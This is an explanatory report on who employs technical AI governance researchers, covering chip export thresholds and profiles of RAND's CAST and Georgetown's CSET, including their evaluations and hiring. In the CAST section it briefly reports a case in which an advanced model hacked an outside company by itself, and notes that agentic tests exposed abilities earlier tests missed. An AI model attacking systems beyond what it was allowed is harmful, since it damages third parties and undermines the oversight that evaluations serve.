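# Employers of technical AI governance researchers and whom they hire

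## What technical AI governance research is and who employs people to do it

Technical AI governance is technical analysis and tool-building that helps people decide on, carry out or enforce rules for artificial intelligence. Examples include testing an AI model for dangerous abilities before its release and finding out whether an inspector could tell what the chips in a data center are computing. Government agencies and AI companies employ people to do this work, as do think tanks, universities, nonprofits and research contractors.

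The usual definition comes from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a catalog of 101 research questions whose first version appeared in 2024. "Technical" refers to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "AI governance" to the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Technical work can help by identifying where a rule is needed, showing officials which of several rules would work better, or providing a new means of enforcement. The definition excludes research that directly aims to make AI systems safer, unless it also supports governance. For example, it excludes training a model to refuse dangerous requests but includes building a test that a regulator could use to check the refusals.

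The 33 authors include staff of several organizations that hire for this work, which may be one reason the definition is so broad.

### Capacities and targets

Reuel and colleagues divide the field by six capacities, which are things people who govern AI need to be able to do, and four targets, which are the parts of AI those capacities apply to. The targets are data, compute (the computing power, mostly specialized chips, that trains and runs AI models), models and algorithms, and deployment, which is the use of AI in the world. They apply four of the capacities to each target separately. The other two, operationalization and ecosystem monitoring, apply to all four targets at once.

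| Capacity | What it allows people to do | Target in the example | Example of a research question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluate AI systems and their effects on society | Compute | Which properties of a chip best show that it suits AI training? |
| Access | Study systems and data from outside the developer, at an acceptable cost to privacy | Models | What kinds of audit can an outsider run with only partial access to a model? |
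| Verification | Check claims about how a system was built and how it behaves | Compute | How can an inspector confirm where a chip is? |
| Security | Protect systems from theft, tampering and unauthorized use | Models | Which measures would stop an adversary from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work? |
| Operationalization | Turn laws and principles into concrete technical requirements | All | Which properties of a system indicate risk reliably enough for a rule to refer to them? |
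| Ecosystem monitoring | Follow how AI development and use are changing | All | How far can trends in current systems predict future ones? |

The pairing matters for hiring because changing the target can change the skills needed. For data, verification might mean confirming which dataset a developer used to train a model, which calls for knowledge of machine learning and statistics. For compute, it might mean locating a chip by timing its replies to a network of trusted servers, which is work for hardware engineers and cryptographers.

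Model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, falls under assessment. It is probably the best-known part of the field, but it is only one cell of the grid. Reuel and colleagues write that the capacities overlap and do not cover everything.

### A threshold for chips and the work it created

A US rule on chip exports illustrates why governments need this research. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which administers export controls, restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The new entry covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and that reached a computing score of 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit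 operations per second. Exporters had to use the highest figures that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by missing either one. A month later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it was offering a new chip in China, the A800, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600 for the existing A100, and its other main specifications were the same or nearly so, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported. Nvidia said the A800 could not be programmed to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach it. Nvidia could legally export both the A800 and a second chip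 for the Chinese market, the H800, which also stayed under 600, according to Fortune (2023).

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, uses the episode in its guide *Technical governance* to argue that policymakers who agree on a goal can still fail to achieve it because of a technical detail. The episode also shows that "technical expertise" covers many separate jobs.

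Some technical AI governance research involves checking chips against regulatory thresholds. Large AI models train on many chips that constantly exchange data, so officials had chosen the speed of that exchange, called bandwidth, as a criterion. The criterion was useful only if a chip with a third less bandwidth was much worse at training. By October 2023 the Bureau believed that chips like the A800 offered "nearly comparable" training capability, according to CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. When the Bureau then issued a new threshold, CSET's analysts checked more than 100 chips against it one by one. They could not find the silicon area of some chips, so they could not calculate one of the required figures for them. Much of this is desk research, but the analyst has to know which numbers on a data sheet matter.

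Finding out where chips go is a different task. Reuters drew Nvidia's confirmation by reporting that Chinese computer sellers were advertising products with the A800. A researcher doing this systematically would search sellers' advertisements, customs data and company registers. Reuel and colleagues describe high-end chips as easy to smuggle and note that nobody can reliably establish a chip's location or owner once it has left the country. They list mapping supply chains among the open problems.

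Another task is drafting better thresholds, which requires working through borderline chip designs before manufacturers do. In October 2023 the Bureau stopped using the rate at which chips exchange data as a criterion. CSET's analysts thought officials probably wanted to lower the computing score threshold to 1,600, but that alone would have caught gaming chips and discontinued models that nobody wanted to control. So the Bureau added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimeters, and a separate test of whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. A data-center chip now needed a regular license if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. For example, a data-center chip that scores 1,600 with 270 square millimeters of silicon has a density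 of about 5.93 and needs the regular license. With 300 square millimeters, the same score gives a density of 5.33, which puts the chip in a less restrictive category.

The drafter also has to write a rule that exporters can follow. One commenter complained that only a small group with expertise in both export law and semiconductors could fully understand the first version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule. Officials disagreed in the preamble to the revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), but they still simplified the calculation.

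Checking compliance involves other people too. According to CSET, foundries, which make chips to customers' designs, had no technology for calculating the score or the density from a design file and relied mainly on what customers told them. The Bureau therefore gave foundries a cruder warning sign, requiring them to investigate further if a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

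CSET's analysts also pointed out that in 2023 Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips through cloud providers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, and in November 2026 the Bureau issued its own rule, summarized in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will give companies from China or other restricted countries access to a combined score of more than 12 million. TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centers count together toward the limit. In 2022 compliance staff mainly had to read a brochure, but they now have to establish who ultimately owns a data center's customers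 and how much computing each customer uses.

Reuel and colleagues include a guide that matches their problems to seven technical backgrounds, which gives a rough idea of who might fill these jobs. They suggest machine learning theorists and hardware engineers for the question of chip specifications, cryptographers and hardware engineers for verifying a chip's location, and people in applied machine learning for turning policy goals into requirements. Supply-chain mapping appears under none of the seven, perhaps because it depends more on trade records than on engineering.

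### The employers and how they raise money

The Bureau and Nvidia each have their own technical staff. Several kinds of organization outside government and the AI companies also employ people to do this work. Many are think tanks, research organizations that study policy problems and try to inform policymakers.

- Large policy research institutes, of which RAND is the best known, study many public problems and have added AI to the list.
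- Data-centered university think tanks, such as CSET, collect and analyze large bodies of data for policymakers from inside a university.
- Specialist AI governance institutes, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, work on AI policy alone.
- AI safety nonprofits, such as Palisade Research, study the dangers of advanced AI and bring their findings to policymakers.
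- Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are US centers that a private nonprofit, university or company runs under a long-term agreement with a federal agency; they and other government contractors work on AI assurance, the production of evidence that a system is safe, secure and reliable enough for a stated use.
- University centers, such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, do the work alongside teaching and academic publishing.
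- European nonprofits, such as interface in Germany, work mainly on European policy.

A research nonprofit has no shareholders and usually little to sell, so it pays its staff from contracts, grants and gifts. Under a contract, a client, often a government agency, orders a defined piece of work and receives a product. A grant supports work that the researchers have usually proposed themselves, and the funder expects reports on it. Donors who make gifts ask for the least in return. Any of this money may be restricted, meaning the recipient must spend it on a named project, or unrestricted, meaning the recipient may spend it as it chooses. An organization that relies on restricted money can find it hard to hire anyone before it has a project for them.

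A single project can draw on many of these sources. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge awards from the US National Science Foundation, a doctoral studentship from a British research council, a grant from OpenAI, and a gift from Project Liberty. Three authors had money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work.

### What a job advertisement can show

An employer's hiring profile covers both the education, skills, experience and commitments it asks for and those of the people it hires. Job advertisements are good evidence of what an employer asks for. They usually list minimum requirements and preferences, and many also give the salary, the location, any citizenship requirement, and whether the post is a term appointment (a job with a fixed end date). Some describe the selection process, including any work test, a sample task that applicants complete,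 often for pay.

Job advertisements are poor evidence of whom employers hire. An employer that advertises for someone with a master's degree and gets 300 applicants may well choose someone with a doctorate. It may also drop a preference that no applicant meets, or leave the post empty. The phrase "a PhD or equivalent experience" doesn't show how often experience alone has been enough. Employers also hire some people without advertising because they already know them from a fellowship, a temporary, mentored research post that often doubles as a trial. Staff biographies show some of what advertisements miss, but they cover only people who were hired and stayed.

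General advice about the job market needs similar care. An 80,000 Hours guide says that people with fairly modest technical credentials often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington. The guide draws on interviews with experts, but 80,000 Hours recommends this career and names Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field, as its main funder. The claim is about demand for a type of person, and readers can test whether it holds for a particular employer by looking at whom that employer has hired.

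### What the research is for, and who should do it

People who agree on the facts of the chip episode can still disagree about what went wrong in 2022. If officials didn't know how much the speed of data exchange between chips mattered, the remedy is better measurement, and an employer should look for hardware engineers. Someone who blames the drafting will want people who can read both a regulation and a data sheet, and who can think like the company being regulated. Those who expect companies to evade any threshold will favor research on enforcement, either by tracing shipments or by building chips whose location can be verified.

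Even some people who study that last idea criticize it. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware for monitoring large AI projects could also be used to spy on legitimate users, and that technical fixes can crowd out democratic decisions about what a rule should achieve. Employers who take these warnings seriously have reason to hire lawyers and political scientists alongside engineers, or to publish for readers beyond the agency that writes the rule.

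Employers of technical AI governance researchers differ on what the research is for and who should do it, and they have to decide both before they can advertise a job.

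## RAND and its Center on AI, Security, and Technology

RAND is a nonprofit research organization that has studied public problems such as health care, education and national security since 1948. Governments sponsor much of its research. It also runs four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and a graduate school of public policy. Its main group for technical AI governance is the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which had more than 75 people in June 2026, according to RAND's job advertisement for an *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist*.

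In the RAND interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo, CAST's founding director, says that somebody has to bring technologists, national security officials and policymakers together. He argues that CAST can do it because its staff understand the technology and the national security community already finds RAND credible.

The 2022 chip threshold shows why both technical and policy skills are useful. An engineer who saw that the bandwidth limit would not work would still have had to get the Commerce Department's attention, persuade its officials and offer a replacement that exporters could follow. A policy analyst with good contacts could have done all of this without knowing whether the limit was right. RAND employs both, and officials who receive their joint report already know the institution. RAND can also draw on specialists from its other programs, such as Ismael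 Arciniegas Rueda, a senior RAND economist who leads CAST's work on AI energy. Because donors fund much of CAST's research, its staff can start on a question before any agency orders a study.

Most of the evidence that governments trust CAST comes from RAND itself. In its job advertisements, RAND claims that the White House, US departments, and the EU and UK governments have used its research, but it doesn't name any decisions that changed as a result. Paid commissions are better evidence, and in early 2026 RAND told applicants for a post in AI cyber testing that government agencies would directly commission many of their evaluations.

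### From two centers to one

RAND formed CAST on October 1, 2025, by merging two centers that had shared this work. The Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as AI and biotechnology, change competition between countries. The Meselson Center worked on reducing risks from biological threats and emerging technologies.

The two centers' subjects had already begun to overlap. RAND's job advertisement *AI Evaluations Research Associate* shows that in June 2025 TASP was recruiting people to test AI models for biological risks. According to another RAND advertisement from that year, the Meselson Center, which focused on biology, was looking for someone to lead its work on AI security policy.

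CAST belongs to RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. Jim Mitre, who had run the division, became chief research officer, as RAND (2026) announced in January. Matan Chorev, his deputy director, took over the division on March 12 (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). Chorev came from the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. Nevo, who still directs CAST, came from Google, where his team used machine learning to forecast floods.

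Some related research now happens outside CAST. TASP's July 2025 advertisement for policy residents, *AI Policy Research Resident*, included openings on a team studying the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). By March 2026, TASP had a separate center for that subject, so applicants interested in international strategy may want to look there too.

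### What CAST studies

RAND lists eight research areas for CAST. Researchers on compute estimate how much computing power the most advanced AI needs and look for policies that work through computing power, such as export controls. Those on AI security study how to protect AI systems from theft and attack, and assess what AI could do in a cyberattack. Nevo considers cyberattacks the most imminent danger from AI. In July 2026 he cited a case from that week in which an advanced model had hacked an outside company by itself.

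CAST has also advised the US government and AI companies on building data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable nation states. These states can spend billions of dollars and combine hacking with physical intrusion and help from insiders, so defenders need expertise in physical and personnel security as well as software security.

The energy researchers study where the electricity for AI will come from. For a 2025 report, Arciniegas Rueda and six colleagues reviewed the literature, talked with experts and identified 66 barriers to expanding US power capacity. They sorted the barriers into four groups: slow permits, costly procedures for connecting to the grid, underused transmission lines and a shortage of supplementary generation. They estimated that their proposals could make another 92 to 297 gigawatts available by 2030, a wide range that gives data center planners only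 a rough guide. The work required an understanding of electricity markets and regulation but very little knowledge of machine learning.

The technology policy and governance team turns technical findings into legal and policy options, sometimes within days or weeks. In 2025, for instance, it answered the White House's request for comments on the AI Action Plan. Researchers in what RAND calls "AIxBio" study how people could misuse AI in biology and how to prevent it. CAST also works on detecting and containing outbreaks, and on "mirror life", a potential form of life built from mirror-image biological molecules. Both subjects fall mostly outside technical AI governance. The eighth area, AI analysts, concerns how CAST does its own research.

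### Canary

CAST's work on model evaluation includes Canary, a joint project with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help. RAND and METR want to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it. METR contributes expertise in testing autonomous behavior and RAND contributes experience in policy research, according to RAND's *Canary*. The Audacious Project, the funding initiative that backs the work, explains in its own *Canary* (2024) that the newest AI systems could answer questions that are hard for PhD students, and that criminals could exploit the same abilities. The initiative raised about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

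RAND described the steps of such an evaluation when it advertised for evaluations researchers in 2025. The team first develops a threat model, a concrete account of how someone could use AI to cause serious harm. It then identifies the bottlenecks, the points where an attempt would probably fail, and designs tests of whether an AI model can get past them. The researchers write software that prompts the model, grades its answers and analyzes the results statistically, and then they explain the results to policymakers. Starting from the threat matters because a model could do well on a biology exam and still be no help with the step where most attackers fail.

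In his July 2026 interview, Nevo said that when RAND began its evaluations three years earlier, AI models "couldn't really do much". He said they can now work with cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers order remotely, to design and make "potentially concerning products" with no person involved. Models were also getting closer to synthesizing pathogens by themselves, he said. RAND also found that tests using AI agents, which can act over many steps, revealed abilities that earlier tests had missed. Tests without agents may therefore have made some models look safer than they were.

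Nevo didn't name a model or give a success rate, so outsiders can't judge how close he meant by "closer." He may have had good reason to leave these details out, since a precise account of what AI can already do would help someone planning an attack. But officials who can't see the details have to rely on RAND's reputation, which makes the trust he described more important.

Canary also complicates the argument for having everyone in one institution. RAND had its own engineers but still went to another organization for expertise in autonomous AI. An official could reasonably conclude that RAND's main advantage is assembling a team and presenting the results, and that some of the best technical people will prefer to work elsewhere.

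### From 1,100 biological tools to 13 red ratings

RAND's *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2025) is a good example of how the center's technical research reaches policymakers. The work began before the merger. RAND's researchers collaborated with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to find out which AI tools for biology most needed safeguards. Such tools speed up drug discovery and other research, but some could also help a person make a biological weapon.

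The researchers started with more than 1,100 publicly available tools from 76 countries and selected 57 that represented the most advanced capabilities. They assessed what each tool could do, how someone could misuse it, how easily people could get it and how mature the technology was. They found that about half needed some attention, rating 13 red (a high priority for reducing the risk) and 15 amber (to be reviewed individually).

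Many of the highest-risk tools were fully open source, and developers can't recall software that people have already downloaded. This helps explain why the researchers recommended assessing tools before development and deployment. They also urged funders to pay for safeguards on data and models, and asked for regular updates to the index because the technology changes quickly.

The ratings give a regulator or research funder a short list to start from, which is much easier to use than a catalog of 1,100 tools. But they depend on judgments about misuse that other experts might make differently, and the shortlist favors advanced tools over older ones that could still be dangerous. When RAND announced the index, it recommended ways to use it but named no government or funder that had adopted it.

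For this study, the researchers needed to understand biology well enough to imagine misuse and AI well enough to judge a tool's abilities, but they didn't have to train a model. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, which is one reason RAND emphasizes multidisciplinary teams so heavily.

### The job ladder

CAST's website directs applicants to RAND's jobs portal, with a separate route for jobs in Europe. Job boards copy the advertisements and can leave them up for months, so applicants should check the portal before preparing an application.

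RAND uses "associate" for two levels of job. A technical AI policy associate is a junior researcher who may have only a bachelor's degree. For residents and research scientists, "associate" is the lowest grade of a more senior job, which usually requires a doctorate or several years of work experience.

RAND's *Technical AI Policy Associate*, from summer 2025, describes a job building quantitative models and forecasts about export controls and AI chips, following developments in data centers and chip manufacturing, writing code and briefing decision-makers. RAND required a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject, such as engineering, law or China studies, but no minimum years of experience. Applicants had to show that they could do rigorous research and were interested in technical AI governance, and a personal blog could count as evidence of that interest. RAND preferred people who knew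 about chip specifications, including memory and interconnect bandwidth, or who could read Chinese sources. A researcher would need these skills to check a list of chips against an export threshold.

For its 2025 evaluations researcher post, RAND required a bachelor's degree and the ability to program in Python. Applicants had to submit a code sample and a writing sample. RAND preferred experience with evaluation software and with techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as giving it tools or training it further.

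Research scientists work on the same subjects as technical AI policy associates, but they can lead projects. For the lowest grade in its June 2025 job posting, *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*, RAND required a PhD, a master's degree with three years of relevant work, or a bachelor's with five. In a version still online in November, RAND asked for only a master's degree, or a bachelor's with one year of work. The duties were almost identical but the advertised pay was lower, so RAND had probably moved the job down a grade.

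RAND's residents take charge of substantial parts of a project, including research design, interviews and report writing, and sometimes produce analysis at short notice. For an April 2026 post, *AI Policy Resident* (2026), RAND sought graduates in public policy, economics, law and similar subjects, but required them to understand AI systems and computing infrastructure. For a June 2026 post, relevant degrees ranged from physics and machine learning to philosophy, and RAND preferred technical knowledge but did not require it.

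Some residents have more specialized jobs. RAND advertised for a Biosecurity Research Resident to run the biological risk work of CAST's AI evaluation team. Another advertisement, on the job board ClearanceJobs, listed mainly technical degrees, including cybersecurity and electrical engineering.

Research leads manage budgets and teams. The 2026 lead for AI cyber testing would build systems to evaluate how AI models perform at each stage of a cyberattack. RAND required at least six years each of technical experience and technical management, plus experience simulating attacks or developing offensive cyber capabilities. The lead for AI security policy needed at least six years of policy work and strong relationships in the field; RAND preferred technical experience but did not require it. A senior research lead oversees the research leads, reports to Nevo, and runs two teams with more than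 15 researchers, according to another RAND advertisement.

RAND's research leads can qualify with a PhD in fields from computer science to international relations, or with a bachelor's degree and enough experience. The education requirements list the PhD first, which could discourage people without one.

| Job and grade | Years of work needed with a bachelor's | With a master's | With a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
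| Technical AI policy associate, 2025 | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Evaluations researcher, 2025 | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Research scientist, associate grade, June 2025 | 5 | 3 | No minimum |
| Research scientist, associate grade, November 2025 | 1 | No minimum | No minimum |
| Resident, associate grade, 2026 | 5 | 3 | No minimum |
| Resident, specialist grade, 2026 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
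| Research lead, specialist grade, 2026 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

The research lead role is harder to qualify for than its figures suggest, because RAND also requires six years of technical work and six of management. A candidate with a bachelor's degree and exactly eight years of work would need to have done both at once for at least four of those years. A PhD holder with three years of work would probably fall short unless RAND counted doctoral research as technical experience.

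RAND has hired at least one research scientist who did not yet have a doctorate. Mauricio Baker held the post by January 2025 while he was a PhD student, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. He had a master's in computer science from Stanford and had worked as a contractor for OpenAI. His research covers export controls and ways to verify international agreements on AI. His case may not be typical, but it shows that RAND has valued relevant experience alongside degrees.

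RAND also asks most applicants for a writing sample, which can be a master's thesis or a course paper. In the 2025 technical posts, people whose work was confidential or produced no shareable writing could instead send a summary of less than a page. This helps industry engineers, who may have years of experience but no work they can publish.

### What the clearance labels mean

ClearanceJobs labels several of these posts "Secret" and the July 2025 resident post "DoE Q or L". These are levels of US security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. Q and L are the Department of Energy's levels.

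The labels make the posts look more restricted than they are. In the text of nearly all the advertisements, RAND calls the ability to obtain and keep a clearance "preferred but not required", so it can hire people who could never get one. Foreign applicants can apply for most of the jobs, but they may be at a disadvantage against equally good American candidates because a clearance requires US citizenship.

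The AI security policy lead was an exception, because RAND required that person to be able to obtain a clearance, which effectively limited the job to US citizens. The lead would work with the White House and the intelligence community, where some of the discussion is likely to be classified. RAND did not require applicants to have a clearance already.

A security clearance can still affect what a researcher does after being hired. Someone without one can study published chip specifications but can't read a classified intelligence assessment of China's chip industry. Applicants interested in a particular project can ask whether it involves classified material.

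### AI analysts and junior jobs

CAST is also trying to automate some of its work through an AI analysts project, which RAND says aims to perform CAST's research "at machine speed and scale". In its one-line description, RAND doesn't attribute any report, dataset or finding to the systems, or say which tasks they would do and who would check the results. There is no public basis yet for judging how well they work.

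Officials listen to RAND partly because they expect its research to be reliable, and a serious AI error in a RAND report would damage that trust. As long as AI systems make mistakes that only a specialist would notice, CAST will need specialists to check the systems' output.

Junior researchers have the most reason to follow the project. Several of the tasks RAND listed for technical AI policy associates, such as monitoring new AI models, analyzing data and writing code, are natural candidates for automation. The advertisements from 2025 include jobs open to people with a bachelor's degree and no experience, while those for residents and research leads in 2026 require a doctorate or years of work experience. RAND may have decided it needs fewer beginners, but a tighter budget or the timing of its recruitment could also explain the difference.

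In June 2026, RAND still expected residents to do some routine work themselves, such as writing literature reviews and following policy developments. Undergraduates can also apply for a temporary post through RAND's *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*. If AI analysts eventually replace junior staff, RAND will have to find another way to give people the years of experience it requires of residents and research leads.

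## Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank inside Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in Washington. Since 2019 it has studied how AI, advanced computing and biotechnology affect security. In June 2024 it had more than 60 staff, including a 14-person data science and engineering team, according to CSET's *Gauging impact with the Map of Science and bibliometrics* (2024). Helen Toner, the executive director, writes in CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) that the center quickly became the largest research organization in the world working on AI policy. RAND's CAST may since have overtaken it.

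RAND's case depends heavily on officials' trust. CSET argues that policy claims about technology should be based on data, and that analysts and data scientists have to build the datasets together. Toner attributes the center's record to a team that combines data skills, foreign languages, national security experience and technical expertise.

The dispute over selling American chips to China shows why that mix could matter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China's military "simply can't rely" on American chips, which would mean that selling more of them to China does little military harm. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 paper by the CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, checks his claim against the Chinese military's own requests to suppliers. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory asked for sixteen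 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US export controls cover.

A specialist on China's military can interpret a request like that, but could read only a small share of thousands of documents and might remember mainly the most striking ones. A data scientist can sort all of them but may not know which distinctions matter to export licensing officials.

### One data team for every subject

Most of CSET's researchers belong to a line of research, a standing team with its own subject. CSET's *Our Research* describes lines on biotechnology, governance, the technology workforce, cybersecurity and AI, and national security applications of AI. Another line, Peer Watch, follows China's efforts to acquire foreign technology and build advanced AI. The data team works with all of these teams.

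CSET uses what management textbooks call a matrix, in which people report to one manager but do much of their work for another team. In 2025 it advertised for a data research analyst who would report to the deputy director of data science and research but lead the data work for one line of research. The analyst would set priorities with that line's researchers, find and evaluate data sources, review code and help write the publications. Fellows, who lead research projects, must in turn plan data projects with the data team and work out how much of its time they will need.

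A central data science team can reuse its methods across lines of research. If each line had its own data scientist, that person would be easier to reach but would probably solve problems that a colleague had already solved. However, with a central team, several lines compete for the same few people, and an analyst with two sets of colleagues may get conflicting instructions about what to do first.

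### The Emerging Technology Observatory

The data team also maintains the Emerging Technology Observatory, a free public platform that CSET launched in 2022. In its launch announcement, the observatory argued that even the biggest and wealthiest organizations may be unable to keep up with new information about technology on their own. Much of its work is what Reuel and colleagues call ecosystem monitoring.

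The center's flagship tool is the Map of Science, which draws on records of more than 200 million academic articles. The software groups articles into clusters based on which ones cite each other, so it can identify research topics that no one defined in advance. Users can see what each cluster is about and which countries publish in it.

CSET's *Emerging Technology Observatory* describes the other tools. The Supply Chain Explorer covers the production of advanced chips, and AGORA collects AI laws, regulations and standards from around the world. Scout helps users find Chinese-language writing on science and technology. The Country Activity Tracker has figures on AI research, patents and investment, while the Research Almanac covers broader research trends. PATHWISE maps education and jobs in emerging technology across US regions.

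In a June 2026 data brief for CSET, Sonali Subbu Rathinam and Ronnie Kinoshita point out that measures of the "AI workforce" often combine jobs that need very different skills. They describe a method for identifying AI development jobs and estimating how many people hold them. The regional results went into the PATHWISE tool.

CSET planned to publish technical data on more than 2,000 advanced semiconductors in 2026. This would speed up checks like the one its analysts made of the 2023 export threshold. If the dataset is good, an official could test a proposed threshold at once on every chip for which the manufacturer publishes the necessary figures.

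### A study of who sells AI to China's military

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines which organizations supply AI to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick study China and military technology, and Daniel Chou is a data scientist. China's government has encouraged civilian companies and universities to work for the military, a strategy it calls military-civil fusion. The United States can restrict suppliers by name if the PLA buys mainly from a few state-owned contractors, but this will be harder if the suppliers include hundreds of less familiar companies.

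The researchers collected contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Each notice describes the purchase and names the winner, and about three-quarters give the price. Most also name up to three bidders.

They first searched for notices containing Chinese terms such as "neural network" and "target recognition". They then tested each notice they found in two ways. First, they compared the project's title with longer lists of words, some pointing toward AI and some away from it. Second, they gave the notice to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, with a standard prompt and their definition of an AI-related purchase. They accepted the result if the tests agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided. This left 2,857 AI-related notices.

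This saved human attention for the doubtful cases, but the title lists included words as general as "data", "server" and "experiment", so the language model probably had to do much of the filtering. A purchase that both tests wrongly classified as AI might not be reviewed again. The definition was also broad. It excluded medical systems but included data collection and hardware that "may" incorporate AI.

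The language model also extracted the price, the winner, the bidders and their bids from each notice. The researchers checked a subset by hand and judged the extraction accurate but gave no error rate.

The researchers also credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, for example, has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, so counting each one separately would make the group look much less important. The researchers used company websites and business registrations to look up every organization that had won at least two contracts. Combining subsidiaries with their parents reduced the number of such organizations from 439 to 338. China Electronics Technology Group had 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company.

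They divided the 338 into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that did not report state ownership. The 243 nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But state-owned enterprises won contracts worth $242.9 million, compared with the vendors' $100.8 million, and their average contract was more than four times as large. The familiar defense contractors still received most of the money, but many newer suppliers also won contracts, and most of those faced no US sanctions.

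The nontraditional vendors are less clearly separate from the state than the count suggests. The biggest winner among them, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the AI company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its owners afterward. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. iFlytek Digital counted as nontraditional because it did not report being state-owned. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

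The report's arithmetic is also worth checking. McFaul and colleagues say the number of award notices rose 16 percent, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The increase is about 20 percent, an error that remained although the report had outside reviewers and a fact-checker.

According to CSET, the Wall Street Journal covered the study as an exclusive, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, took part in a conference about it. CSET also claims that the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. This is good evidence that people in Washington noticed the study, but CSET doesn't name a decision that changed because of it.

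### From award notices to export controls

CSET has since used the same method to study what the PLA asks for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals, again from 2023 and 2024. The researchers translated these into English with a language model and compared the translations with the Chinese originals during their analysis. They thanked Chou for data support but did not list him as an author, probably because he and his colleagues had already built the classification method. A central data team lets later projects reuse work in this way.

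The requests included systems for detecting ships and submarines, generating deepfakes and helping officers choose targets. Many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggested that the PLA was experimenting. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, calls the findings "unusually direct evidence" of what the PLA is investing in.

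Outsiders can't easily check that evidence. Probasco and colleagues did not cite the individual documents, which were sensitive and no longer online, and invited readers with questions to contact them. CSET's method reduces how much officials have to take on trust, but here they still have to trust how CSET selected and read the documents, much as RAND's readers must trust its unpublished test results.

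A request also doesn't show that the PLA bought a system or that the system worked. This became important in April 2026, when McFaul and Bresnick used the records in the debate over chip exports, shortly before the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to discuss new restrictions. They had found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware, but acknowledged that they could not tell from the records how many American chips the PLA was using.

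An Nvidia spokesman objected to a separate analysis of similar records, saying that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the documents showed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*.

McFaul and Bresnick make a second argument that doesn't depend on how many chips the PLA buys. The PLA has requested systems that use commercial models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, and DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. Slowing those companies down would therefore slow the military too. This argument assumes that export controls slow the companies down, and procurement records can't show whether they do.

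An earlier CSET policy brief also found that the PLA was ordering American-designed AI chips, but it warned that an embargo on AI chip exports to China could damage US interests. The brief proposed collecting more open-source intelligence and introducing different export controls.

### What public data miss

Procurement records leave out classified purchases, so McFaul and colleagues say their dataset almost certainly understates what the PLA buys. The Observatory's other sources also have gaps. Its publication data can miss corporate research, since a company can develop a new training method for months without releasing a paper or filing a patent. New topics may be slow to appear on the Map of Science because articles need time to collect citations. AGORA contains the text of AI laws, which doesn't show how well governments enforce them.

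CSET is trying to fix some of these problems with better processing. Its data team is leading Project ATLAS, which will use language models to extract information from scientific papers and look for emerging fields. This could find useful signals earlier, but it can't detect unpublished work.

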